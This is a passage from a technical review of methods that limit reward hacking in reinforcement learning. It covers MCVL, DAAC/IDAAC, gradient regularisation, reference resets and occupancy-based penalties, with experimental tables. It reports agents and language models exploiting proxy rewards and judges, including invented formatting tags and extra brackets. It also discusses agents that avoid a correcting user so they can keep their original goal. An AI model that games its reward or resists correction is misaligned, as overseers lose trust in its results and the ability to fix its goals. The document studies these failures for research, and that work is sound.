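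Opryshko and colleagues ran ten random seeds per task and compared MCVL with three agents that had the same pretraining. The first was the ordinary learner that MCVL builds on, which was Double DQN in the gridworlds and TD3 (an actor-critic method for continuous actions) on the robots. The second learned from the true reward, which MCVL never receives. The third kept its pretrained policy and stopped learning.

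The ordinary learners pursued the loopholes, while MCVL finished close to the true-reward agent on all seven tasks. The frozen policy did much worse than MCVL on the robot tasks, so MCVL had clearly kept learning. In three gridworlds, MCVL reached good performance sooner than the true-reward agent. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that rejecting records that would sharply change behaviour made early training easier.

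In Tomato Watering, MCVL prevented hacking only when the researchers supplied a model of the environment for the scoring rollouts that was unaffected by the bucket's illusion.

Unfamiliar inputs also weakened the check. Raising the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten changed only what the agent saw, but the reward model's predictions became very inaccurate and detection became less consistent. Removing two walls after pretraining also made detection less reliable. In both cases, ε probably grew because the agent was judging states unlike those in its pretraining data.

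### How much the check contributes

Part of MCVL's success may come from having a reward model trained on clean data. To test this, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after pretraining, trained the policy on its predictions instead of the observed rewards, and accepted every record. This much simpler method matched the true-reward agent on five of the seven tasks.

Without a check, the agent failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of its ten seeds finished below the worst seed of the true-reward agent. It also hacked the reward in Tomato Watering, but that comparison isn't fair, because without a check it had no way to use the corrected model of the environment. In Ant, its average true performance held up, but one seed exploited errors in the frozen reward model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

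The evidence for the check itself is narrower than the main results suggest, because it made a clear difference in only one of seven tasks. Opryshko and colleagues expect the check to matter more when a small pretraining set can't capture the true reward, which is plausible but mostly untested.

Further tests in Box Moving compared variants of the check. Discarding every record with a surprising reward, without forecasting, kept the agent from reaching the best performance because it threw away useful data. Checking every record worked about as well as checking only the surprising ones. Replacing the reward in rejected records with a large negative one worked worse than discarding them, because the forecast copies then learned to avoid the exploit, so the agent could no longer detect what a new record would lead to.

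*Steering RL Training* reports the opposite ranking for reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where separate monitors flagged the hacks. Penalising flagged answers reduced hacking more than screening them out, but when the monitors were inaccurate, penalties also harmed coding performance more. The two results are compatible because a separate monitor can recognise an exploit even if the policy has stopped learning it.

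### Seed data, extra training and true dynamics

MCVL needs seed data free of hacking. Without pretraining, it hacked as much as the ordinary learner in Box Moving. Some runs avoided the hack after 100 pretraining steps, and all of them did after 300, although most had not yet learned the best policy for the safe version.

The gridworld seed data came from copies of the environment without the loophole. Designers who can build such a copy already know the loophole and could often fix the reward directly. The robot tasks are more realistic in this respect, because their seed data came from random actions in the full environment. This worked because random movement seldom triggers the bonuses. Opryshko and colleagues also suggest using human demonstrations, simpler tasks or filtered data as seed data, but did not test these.

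Each check takes 2l extra updates and 2kn rollout steps. That is 10,000 updates and 1,200 steps with the standard gridworld settings. For Ant and HalfCheetah, it is 20,000 updates and 200,000 steps, a fifth as many steps as the whole training run. Checking only surprising rewards kept the total computation down, and training took 1.8 times as long as TD3 on Reacher, 3.0 times on Ant and 4.2 times on HalfCheetah. However, an exploit never triggers a check if its reward exceeds the reward model's prediction by less than the threshold. Since the model keeps learning from accepted records, a bonus that grew slowly enough could avoid ever being checked.

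Most tests used the true environment for the scoring rollouts. That is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to carry out the suspected exploit to score it. In Box Moving, a small network trained on 50 episodes of random exploration replaced the true environment with no loss of performance. Nobody has shown that this works for the robots, where prediction errors would build up over much longer rollouts.

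Opryshko and colleagues also describe failures from their early experiments. Short rollouts favoured an exploit that stayed in one place over the intended policy, which had to cross low-reward states first. When they compared one forecast with the current policy, the forecast sometimes scored higher only because it had trained for longer, so MCVL trains two forecasts. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent could not remove a rock once it was in the goal area, so rollouts from the current state gave both policies the same result. Starting rollouts from the beginning of the episode fixed this.

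### Filtering records to learn faster

Other methods filter experience to make training more efficient. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, measured whether each record in a round of PPO pushed the policy toward actions with higher estimated advantages, and dropped those that pushed the other way. This raised returns and reduced the experience needed on standard control tasks and in RLHF. In a small navigation game, the most harmful records often had advantage estimates with the wrong sign and large errors when compared with averages over many fresh episodes.

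Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *RL-IF* that a record's effect within one round can be misleading. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, some records that looked harmful at first improved the policy over later rounds, which supports MCVL's use of long forecasts. They derived a formula that estimates a record's effect over several rounds without retraining. The rank correlation between its estimates and the measured effects of removing groups of records was 0.19 in Ant and 0.22 in HalfCheetah, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a single-round method. These correlations are weak, so MCVL's compute-heavy approach of training the copies may be hard to replace.

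A record also affects which data the agent collects later. Liu and colleagues found that including this effect barely changed their estimates over two rounds. In Rocks and Diamonds, however, MCVL detected hacking more reliably when its forecast copies collected fresh data.

Neither filter is designed to catch reward hacking. Both score records by advantages calculated from the observed reward, so a record of an exploit that reliably yields high reward would look helpful. MCVL can reject such a record only because its estimates come from data without the exploit.

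### When the new information is correct

The same dependence on old estimates can make MCVL reject accurate data. Suppose that in the four-action example, the seed data contain A, B and C but not D, and the reward model guesses that D is worth 0. The agent tries D and receives 10. The copy trained with this record chooses D, which scores 0 under the old reward model, while the copy trained without it chooses C, which scores 3, so the agent discards the record. It would discard it whether D's true value was −5 or 10. If the initial guess had been 4, the agent would have accepted the record in both cases.

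Opryshko and colleagues tested one kind of correct new information in a version of Box Moving where the +5 cell is at the top and collecting the bonus doesn't interfere with moving the box up. MCVL accepted every record and learned the best policy. The frozen reward model assigns no reward to the new bonus here either, but the policy that collects it scores no lower under that model. After accepting the records, the agent can learn that the bonus is worth 5.

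This shows that MCVL doesn't just reject anything surprising, but it may still reject a genuine reward that requires giving up a familiar one. If the designers of the original Box Moving task had wanted the agent to press the bottom cell, the agent would have received the same records and rejected them for the same reason. The main experiments provide little evidence about this case, because on five of the seven tasks an agent that learned nothing new about rewards did as well as one trained on the true reward.

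The problem goes back to the theory behind MCVL, current utility optimisation, in which an agent judges possible changes to itself by its present goals. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite its own code, accepts a rewrite only after proving it useful by its current utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that judges changes this way will not choose to alter its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum. If the program judges the future by its current goal, it leaves the bug alone, because using it would make its future self stop trying to win. But the paper warns that such an agent would also resist correction if its designers had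 specified the wrong goal, and might modify itself so that it no longer learns or explores.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger with an earlier version of Rocks and Diamonds. The reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent passes a user, who corrects it. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function and foresees how a correction would change its behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would always guide its actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

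MCVL forecasts how learning would change its behaviour, though it doesn't choose its actions to avoid correction. If its pretraining had rewarded rocks, it would probably discard the first records that rewarded diamonds instead. Designers who change the reward on purpose would therefore need to switch off the check or pretrain the estimates again.

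## Flat optima, overfitted value estimates and generalisation

MCVL became less reliable when the agent met situations that its pretraining data didn't cover. That is a failure of generalisation, a word with two meanings here. In the usual sense, a policy generalises if it performs well in environments or on prompts it didn't train on. In the other sense, a policy trained on a proxy reward generalises if it stays good by the true reward as training changes it. A chatbot that has learned to exploit a reward model will probably get just as much proxy reward on new prompts, so it generalises in the usual sense but not in the other.

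Value functions are mainly relevant to the usual sense, because an overfitted critic can damage the policy trained alongside it. Work on the other sense has studied the shape of the reward around a policy, and its main method doesn't use a critic.

### How a shared critic damages a policy

Agents that learn from images often use one network for both the policy and the critic. The early layers turn the image into a list of features. One small output layer turns those features into action probabilities, and another turns them into a value. Training the critic therefore changes the features the policy uses.

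Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that using one network for both the policy and the value function leads to overfitting, because predicting a value takes more information than choosing an action. In their example, two levels of a video game called Ninja have opening screens that differ only in colours and background patterns. Moving right is the best action in both. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The only reward is 10 for reaching the goal, so with γ = 0.99 the opening screen is worth 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one.

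Nothing in the visible layout explains the difference, so the critic can reduce its error only by recognising the level. For example, it may learn that a black background means a nearby goal and a blue one a distant goal. The shared features then encode the background, and the policy may come to depend on it, even though the background doesn't indicate the distance to the goal in a new level.

To check this, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of the same game. Agents that had seen more levels scored higher on new ones, but their value predictions had larger errors. This is weak evidence, because the number of levels could cause both trends by itself. More levels are harder to memorise and give the policy more varied practice. Their results on one Ninja level are more convincing. The value estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels rose in almost a straight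 line as it approached the goal, while those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. The near-linear rise suggests that the first agent's features encoded the number of steps left.

### DAAC and IDAAC

The obvious remedy is to use separate networks. According to Raileanu and Fergus, earlier work had found that this alone made training much worse, because the policy's own gradients are too sparse and noisy to teach a network useful visual features. Their method, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), gives the policy network something else to predict, the advantage of each action. The policy network, with parameters θ, maximises

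J_PPO + α_s · S − α_a · E[ (A_θ(s, a) − Â)² ]

and the value network, with parameters φ, minimises

E[ (V_φ(s) − G)² ]

J_PPO is PPO's usual clipped objective, S is a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random, and the two α's are weights. Â is the generalized advantage estimate calculated from the value network, and G is the discounted return the agent received after state s.

Advantages depend less on the level than values do. In the Ninja example, an action that wastes one step lowers the return by about 0.08 in the short level and 0.06 in the long one. The two levels' advantage targets therefore differ by 0.02, compared with 1.8 for their value targets, so the policy network gains little by telling the levels apart. However, the ratio between the levels is the same for advantages as for values, so advantages still carry some information about the level.

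Invariant DAAC (IDAAC) adds an adversary. A further network, the discriminator, receives the policy network's features for two observations from the same episode and outputs D, the probability that the first one came earlier. Its loss is −log D if that is right and −log(1 − D) if it is wrong. The layers that produce the features train to minimise

−½ log D − ½ log(1 − D)

This is lowest at D = ½, when the discriminator can only guess. Features that don't reveal the order of two observations can't reveal how many steps remain. (The paper's printed loss for the discriminator adds both of its terms for every pair. That must be a slip, because the sum is also lowest at D = ½, which would give the two networks the same goal.)

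The main tests used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Each agent trained on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and then played levels from the full range. The scores below are averages over all the games, scaled so that PPO scores 100.

| Method | Training levels | Full range of levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
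| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

UCB-DrAC alters the images during training so that the agent learns to ignore their appearance. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) alternates ordinary policy updates with phases that train the policy network to predict values. PPG did best on the training levels, but DAAC did better than PPG on the full range of levels, as the theory would predict. The adversary added 1.4 points on the full range, well within the variation of about 6 points between runs.

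Raileanu and Fergus tested the parts of DAAC by comparing it with two variants on four games. One kept the separate value network but had the policy network predict values instead of advantages, and the other used a single network to predict everything. Both did worse than DAAC on training and test levels. They acknowledged that they had no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

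### What later work confirmed and revised

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information the features contain about which training level the agent is in. When PPO used separate networks for the policy and critic on Procgen, this information fell by 20% in the policy's features and rose by 35% in the critic's. Separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity doesn't explain the benefit. These results support the central claim made in 2021.

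They also supplied some of the missing theory. Let n be the number of training levels, M the largest possible return, and I the information that the policy's features carry about the level. Then

return on training levels − return on all levels ≤ √(8M² · I / n)

With 200 levels, a largest return of 10 and features that identify every level (I = ln 200 = 5.3), the limit on the gap is 4.6. Reducing I by 20% lowers it to 4.1. This limit is loose, given that the gap can't exceed 20, but it links memorising levels to poor generalisation without assuming anything about advantages.

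The advantage predictions have been less successful. Garcin and colleagues added them to three algorithms and saw no noticeable effect on performance. Separating PPO's networks was enough to improve its scores on both training and new levels, contrary to the earlier report that separation alone ruins training.

PPG's policy network benefits from learning to predict values, provided it learns from large and varied batches of data, so value prediction is not harmful in itself. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the policy benefits from learning whatever stays the same across levels, and that which quantity it predicts matters less. Altering the images during training, which makes the data more varied, helped all three algorithms.

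A critic with its own network still influences the policy through the advantages it supplies. Garcin and colleagues found that the policy's features contained 37% more information about values with separate networks than with a shared one, even though they were not trained on a value loss. They traced this to the critic's effect on the data. Its estimates steered the policy toward states that were informative about values, which generally made performance worse.

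*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) still uses DAAC, including its advantage predictions, to train a policy that selects optimisers and how long to run them.

Separate networks protect the policy from the critic's overfitting, but the critic can still overfit. For example, DAAC's value estimates still rose linearly over the course of a Ninja level. Memorised values are unreliable in a new environment, which is a problem for any method that uses a critic to flag suspicious actions. Language-model trainers that keep a critic usually make it a separate model, which largely avoids the problem of shared features, but the critic can still memorise training prompts.

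### Penalising large gradients

GAA was based on the idea that reward-hacking policies are sharp, meaning that small changes to them lose a lot of reward, and its author found some sign of this in the parameters of a small model. Ackermann and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called gradient regularisation. It uses the policy gradient rather than a learned critic, and their trainer, Dr.GRPO, has no value function.

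Ideally, training would maximise the proxy reward minus the reward model's error on the policy's current answers. Measuring that error would require new human comparisons throughout training, so Ackermann and colleagues penalise the squared length of the gradient instead:

maximise J(θ) − (c/2) · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

J is the average proxy reward and c is the penalty strength. The gradient of J is zero at the top of any peak, however sharp, so the penalty doesn't distinguish between policies that have finished training. It has an effect only while the policy is still climbing. At the same small distance from the top, a peak that curves ten times as strongly has a gradient ten times as large and, because the penalty grows with the square of the gradient, a penalty a hundred times as large.

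Following this objective exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. A finite-difference estimate replaces them:

1. Calculate the gradient g₁ of the loss, which is −J, on a batch of answers.
2. Move the parameters by ε · g₁, a small step that makes the loss worse, and calculate the gradient g₂ there on the same answers.
3. Restore the parameters and update them with g₁ + c · (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

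The penalty adds little to the total time because generating answers takes most of it. In one experiment, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.06 seconds without the penalty and 0.15 seconds with it.

If c equals ε, g₁ cancels out and the update uses only g₂. This is close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older technique that trains on the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. The mathematics experiments set both c and ε to 0.001, so, going by the published code, they tested this special case.

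The four-action example shows what the penalty does to a simple policy. With one adjustable score per action, each component of the gradient is an action's probability times its advantage, so large advantages attract the penalty, much as they do in GAA. Suppose that training has narrowed the choice to C, with an estimated value of 3, and D, with an estimated value of 10 and a true value of −5. If p is the probability of D, then J is 3 + 7p and the squared gradient is 98p²(1 − p)². With c = 1, the objective is

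3 + 7p − 49p²(1 − p)²

This rises until p is about 0.10, falls until p is about 0.34, and then rises to 10 at p = 1. If D starts out rare, the policy stops at a probability of 0.10 and a true value of 2.2, whereas ordinary training would end at −5. If D starts above 0.34, the policy ends up choosing it every time. The penalty would restrain the policy just as much if D really were worth 10.

### From flat optima to accurate rewards

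The theoretical argument for gradient regularisation links four claims, and all but the first need their own assumptions.

| Claim | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Penalising gradients leads to flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters cost little proxy reward | None beyond established results on training neural networks |
| At a flat maximum, small changes to the policy's actions also cost little proxy reward | Actions are lists of numbers, normally distributed around an average that the parameters can shift in every direction |
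| Similar actions therefore seldom receive very different proxy rewards | The slope of the proxy reward changes gradually |
| Fewer such pairs means fewer errors by the reward model | The true reward never changes faster than a fixed rate L as the action changes |

The second claim comes from *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025), which studied continuous control. In its simulations, policies with flatter rewards also coped better with changes to the environment's dynamics and reward function. Ackermann and colleagues' version gives an upper limit on the size of the action change the policy can tolerate, but the rest of the argument needs a lower limit.

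The last claim has an explicit formula. Let P be the share of pairs of sampled actions that lie within a distance δ of each other but differ by more than K in proxy reward, with K greater than Lδ. The reward model's loss then exceeds the loss of a perfect model by at least

2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most 0.5, and a tenth of all pairs are similar but differ by more than 3 in proxy reward, the excess is at least 0.022. Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69.

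Under this formula, sharp differences between similar actions prove that the reward model is wrong, but a reward model without them can still be wrong, because it may overrate a whole region of similar actions by the same amount. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that their method avoids optima that are flat but wrong, and that it could even cause reward hacking if the proxy reward has such optima.

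Language models don't meet the assumptions, because they choose among discrete tokens and there is no obvious distance between two answers. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning. They concede that in mathematics the true reward might be zero for every answer except one, which would break the smoothness assumption. The theory suits image generation better because images vary continuously. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that reward models for images are very sharp, and that flattening them over small changes to the image and the parameters reduced reward hacking.

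Flatness can also be defined over policies instead of parameters. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks for policies whose reward stays high across all policies within a certain KL divergence, which avoids having to work out how changes in parameters affect actions. *SHAPO* (2026) shows that optimising for the worst policy in a neighbourhood amounts to risk aversion under uncertainty about the current policy. Searching for flat optima is therefore a form of conservatism.

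### Reference resets

Before testing the explicit penalty, Ackermann and colleagues examined a simpler technique called reference resets. Training starts with an ordinary KL penalty, but at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps, the current policy replaces the base policy as the reference.

Resets achieved much higher true reward than any fixed KL penalty strength. Lowering the strength in stages without moving the reference also helped, but not as much. In theory, though, resets should achieve nothing that a weaker penalty couldn't. Each period ideally multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), so k periods multiply it by exp(kr/β), as would a single run with penalty strength β/k.

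Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to flatness. In a run with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient grew at the start of each period and shrank once the reward had levelled off. The policy's sharpness and the reward model's loss fell as the gradient shrank, so the next period began with a more accurate reward model. They also suggest that resets work better than gradually weakening the penalty because resets keep the policy near the good region it has just found, which could help even if flatness played no part.

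The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's summary of a Reddit post to the reference summary.

| Model | KL penalty | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets need many more training steps because the gradient shrinks only after the reward has stopped rising. The explicit penalty is meant to have the same effect sooner.

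### Results with a reward model, fixed rules and a model as judge

Ackermann and colleagues tested gradient regularisation without any KL penalty on small Qwen2.5 models. When the reward came from a learned reward model, they measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. In the other tests, they measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward in those tests came either from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format, or from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that judged correctness, combined with the same format rules.

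| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
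| Model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row of the table, with the widest margin where the reward was easiest to exploit. Without a penalty, policies learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the gradient grew as this reward hacking began. With the penalty, training with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge worked as well as training with a 4-billion-parameter judge without it, and took about the same time.

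The comparison with the KL penalty is fairest for the reward-model tests, where Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of both penalties. They repeated the 1.5B test with two more starting policies and reward models. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points, but reference resets did best with the most accurate reward model. They stopped these runs early based on the win rate during training, so the results don't show how the methods perform over longer training. In the mathematics tests, they tuned neither penalty's strength and used a higher learning rate for gradient regularisation.

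When fixed rules set the reward, the policy trained without a penalty concentrated on the easy format reward, while the regularised policy gave up a little of that reward and got more answers right. On the harder MATH problems, gradient regularisation reached 57.6% and ordinary training 54.8%. After the first 250 steps, ordinary training kept improving on the easiest fifth of the problems but got worse on the rest. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, but it looks more like interference between tasks, since getting fewer problems right also lowers the reward.

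The most direct evidence that the method steers training to where the reward model is accurate comes from a small Qwen model. Strong regularisation lowered the reward model's loss below its starting level, which neither the KL penalty nor resets did. But some implementation choices mattered more than the theory suggests. In single runs on the summarising task, reusing the same answers for g₂ gave a best win rate of 58.4%. Sampling new answers, which is theoretically more correct, gave at most 53.0%, perhaps because it adds noise. Perturbing all the parameters, instead of leaving out the first and last layers, gave at most 53.6%.

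Flat optima may also preserve variety. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) applied a form of SAM at regular intervals while training small models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. A measure of how much random changes to the parameters raised the loss fell from 0.44 under GRPO to 0.06. For their main model, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, while accuracy on a single attempt went from 15.6% to 15.2%. Both changes are within the margins of error. The clearer result is that problems the starting model could solve and the trained model could not made up 6.3% of all problems after GRPO, but only 2.8% after the flatter version. The policy was less extreme in that it kept more probability on rare correct answers, although they didn't test reward hacking.

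### Loopholes that are broad and easy

In an independent test, gradient regularisation only delayed hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

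| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Restricted directions (best setting after two passes) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

The last method trains briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which the parameters move. Reinforcement learning can then change the parameters only along those directions. Like MCVL, this method needs data free of the loophole. The experiment is preliminary, and the paper doesn't give the strength of the gradient penalty, so a stronger penalty might have worked for longer. Even so, total collapse after two passes is hard to reconcile with the idea that hacking policies are generally sharp. A loophole in the prompt may be easy to use in many slightly different ways,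 in which case a policy that uses it would be on a broad peak.

A commenter on the forum post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* objects that reward hacking is not a natural category for the model or its reward function, so there is no reason to expect a simple property such as sensitivity to parameter changes to identify it.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show how training across many prompts can favour a broad loophole. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication questions, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer to each question. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of rewarded answers. After training, they made up 2.5% when every question had its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 shared one. Accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%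 respectively.

All the questions train the same parameters. Training on a question where a wrong answer is accepted therefore makes that answer more likely on every question, and training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. As a result, the other 63 questions counteract a loophole that works on only one question, but not a loophole that works on all of them. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own parameters, the effect disappeared.

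The ten runs with a fully shared wrong answer varied widely, from 2% to 56%, so their average may exceed 12.8% only by chance. At three times the learning rate, however, the figure rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. These results suggest that the sharing that helps a policy perform well on new prompts also helps it learn a loophole that works on most of them, although the experiment didn't measure flatness. Sharing also affects which errors are worth fixing. Two corrections to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart, and Li and colleagues recommend starting with the wrong answers that the model already gives to many different prompts.

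## Choosing how conservative to be

Almost every method so far has a setting for how cautious the policy should be, such as the penalty strength in CQL or the share in a quantiliser. A policy with too little caution exploits errors, but too much caution can push CQL's estimates far below real returns, and it made the AUP agent in SafeLife stop moving. The best setting depends on the true reward, which isn't available during training.

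### The same estimates with two possible true values

In the four-action example, the best policy under a KL penalty is the base policy weighted by exp(estimated value / temperature). The temperature is the penalty strength, so a higher temperature makes the policy more cautious. The table gives the policy's true value if D is worth −5, as before, and if D is worth 10, as estimated.

| Temperature | Probability of D | True value if D is worth −5 | True value if D is worth 10 |
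|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | −4.76 | 9.75 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −0.61 | 4.99 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.47 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Base policy | 0.01 | 1.62 | 1.77 |
| Exclude D, then take C | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If D is worth −5, all four temperatures do worse than the base policy. The best of any temperature, about 100, beats the base policy by only 0.0002. Excluding D and taking the best remaining action gives 3. But if D is worth 10, excluding it loses 7, and the weakest penalty does best.

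A loophole and a discovery have the same estimates and base probabilities here, so penalty strength alone can't separate them. Telling them apart requires information about where the estimate is reliable. Using this information is how BSPO could keep improving at KL distances where KL-penalised policies got worse.

Even a rough probability of a loophole would help. A designer who thought the two cases equally likely would value D at 2.5 on average and choose C. If the chance of a loophole were below 47%, D would be the better choice.

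### Tuning by trial

Developers usually try several strengths and keep the one that works best, so they need a way to measure true performance. *SelfBC* (2024) did this for TD3+BC. Tight constraints made training stable but kept the policy close to the behaviour policy, while loose ones often made it collapse. The best strength had to be found separately for each task.

Language models show the same problem. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models of several sizes without a KL penalty. The models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from their starting points without collapsing immediately. At similar KL divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had severely over-optimised its reward. A KL divergence that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another, even in the same family.

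One level of conservatism may not suit a whole dataset. *ACL-QL* (2024) points out that CQL applies the same coefficient to every record, however well the data cover the situation it describes.

Jackson and colleagues cite earlier criticism of offline reinforcement learning researchers who tuned their methods in the real environment without reporting it. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead chooses settings by how uncertain a learned model of the environment is. If D is missing from the data, this could reveal that D's value is a guess. It wouldn't help if the data reliably recorded a reward of 10 for D and left out the harm.

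### A bound from the proxy's correlation with the true reward

Some methods calculate the strength from a measure of how good the proxy is. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, use the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They measure a new policy's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, and prove that

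true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

χ² = Σ ( μ_new(s, a) − μ_base(s, a) )² / μ_base(s, a)

Here μ(s, a) is the share of time a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. This chi-squared distance has the same form as CQL's penalty, but it compares the states the policies reach as well as the actions they take there. The bound applies only if r is positive and the new policy visits only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits.

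The proof starts from the proxy reward minus r times the true reward, with both rewards measured in standard deviations. Under the base policy, this difference has a variance of 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much the average difference can rise when the policy moves a given distance from the base policy. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from an increase in the true reward.

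Maximising the bound is equivalent to maximising

proxy return − λ · √χ², where λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A perfect correlation removes the penalty.

In the four-action example, the correlation r is only 0.04. The best policy under this objective never takes A, takes B 39% of the time, C 49% and D 12%, and has a true value of 1.67, slightly better than the base policy's. If D were worth 10, r would be 1, the penalty would disappear and the policy would always take D. The correlation therefore provides information that the temperature doesn't.

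But measuring the correlation requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's actions, and the base policy takes D only 1% of the time. A sample of 50 actions has a 60% chance of containing no D. The proxy and true rewards would then agree on every sampled action, so the measured correlation would be 1, and the policy would always take D and get −5.

### Why visited states matter

Small changes in a policy's actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy when they compared actions, but over time it pushed patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

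They also prove that a very broad class of penalties that compare only actions, including the usual KL penalty, cannot guarantee an improvement. In their counterexample, the base policy leaves a state with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, raising that probability from 1% to 2% barely changes the action probabilities but cuts the discounted time in the state by a third. If the true reward favours staying and the proxy favours leaving, the penalised objective can rise while the true reward falls.

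The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt. They can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because those agents' actions affect what they see next.

### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments, using a discriminator network to estimate how differently two policies visit states and actions. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Without a penalty, automated cars blocked the slip roads to keep motorway traffic moving freely. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions, and in the glucose simulation, it emphasised the cost of insulin. The chatbot was trained on a small reward model, and a larger one served as the true reward. The fifth environment was a version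 of the tomato-watering gridworld used to test MCVL.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
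| Glucose | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The chi-squared penalty on visits had a clear advantage in the glucose and tomato tasks, where penalising actions achieved little or nothing. It also worked over a wider range of strengths. However, these results use the best strength for each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by true reward. They tried strengths from σ down to σ/100 or lower, but the formula would give σ/100 only for a correlation of 0.99995. The experiments therefore support the choice of distance much more than the formula for the strength.

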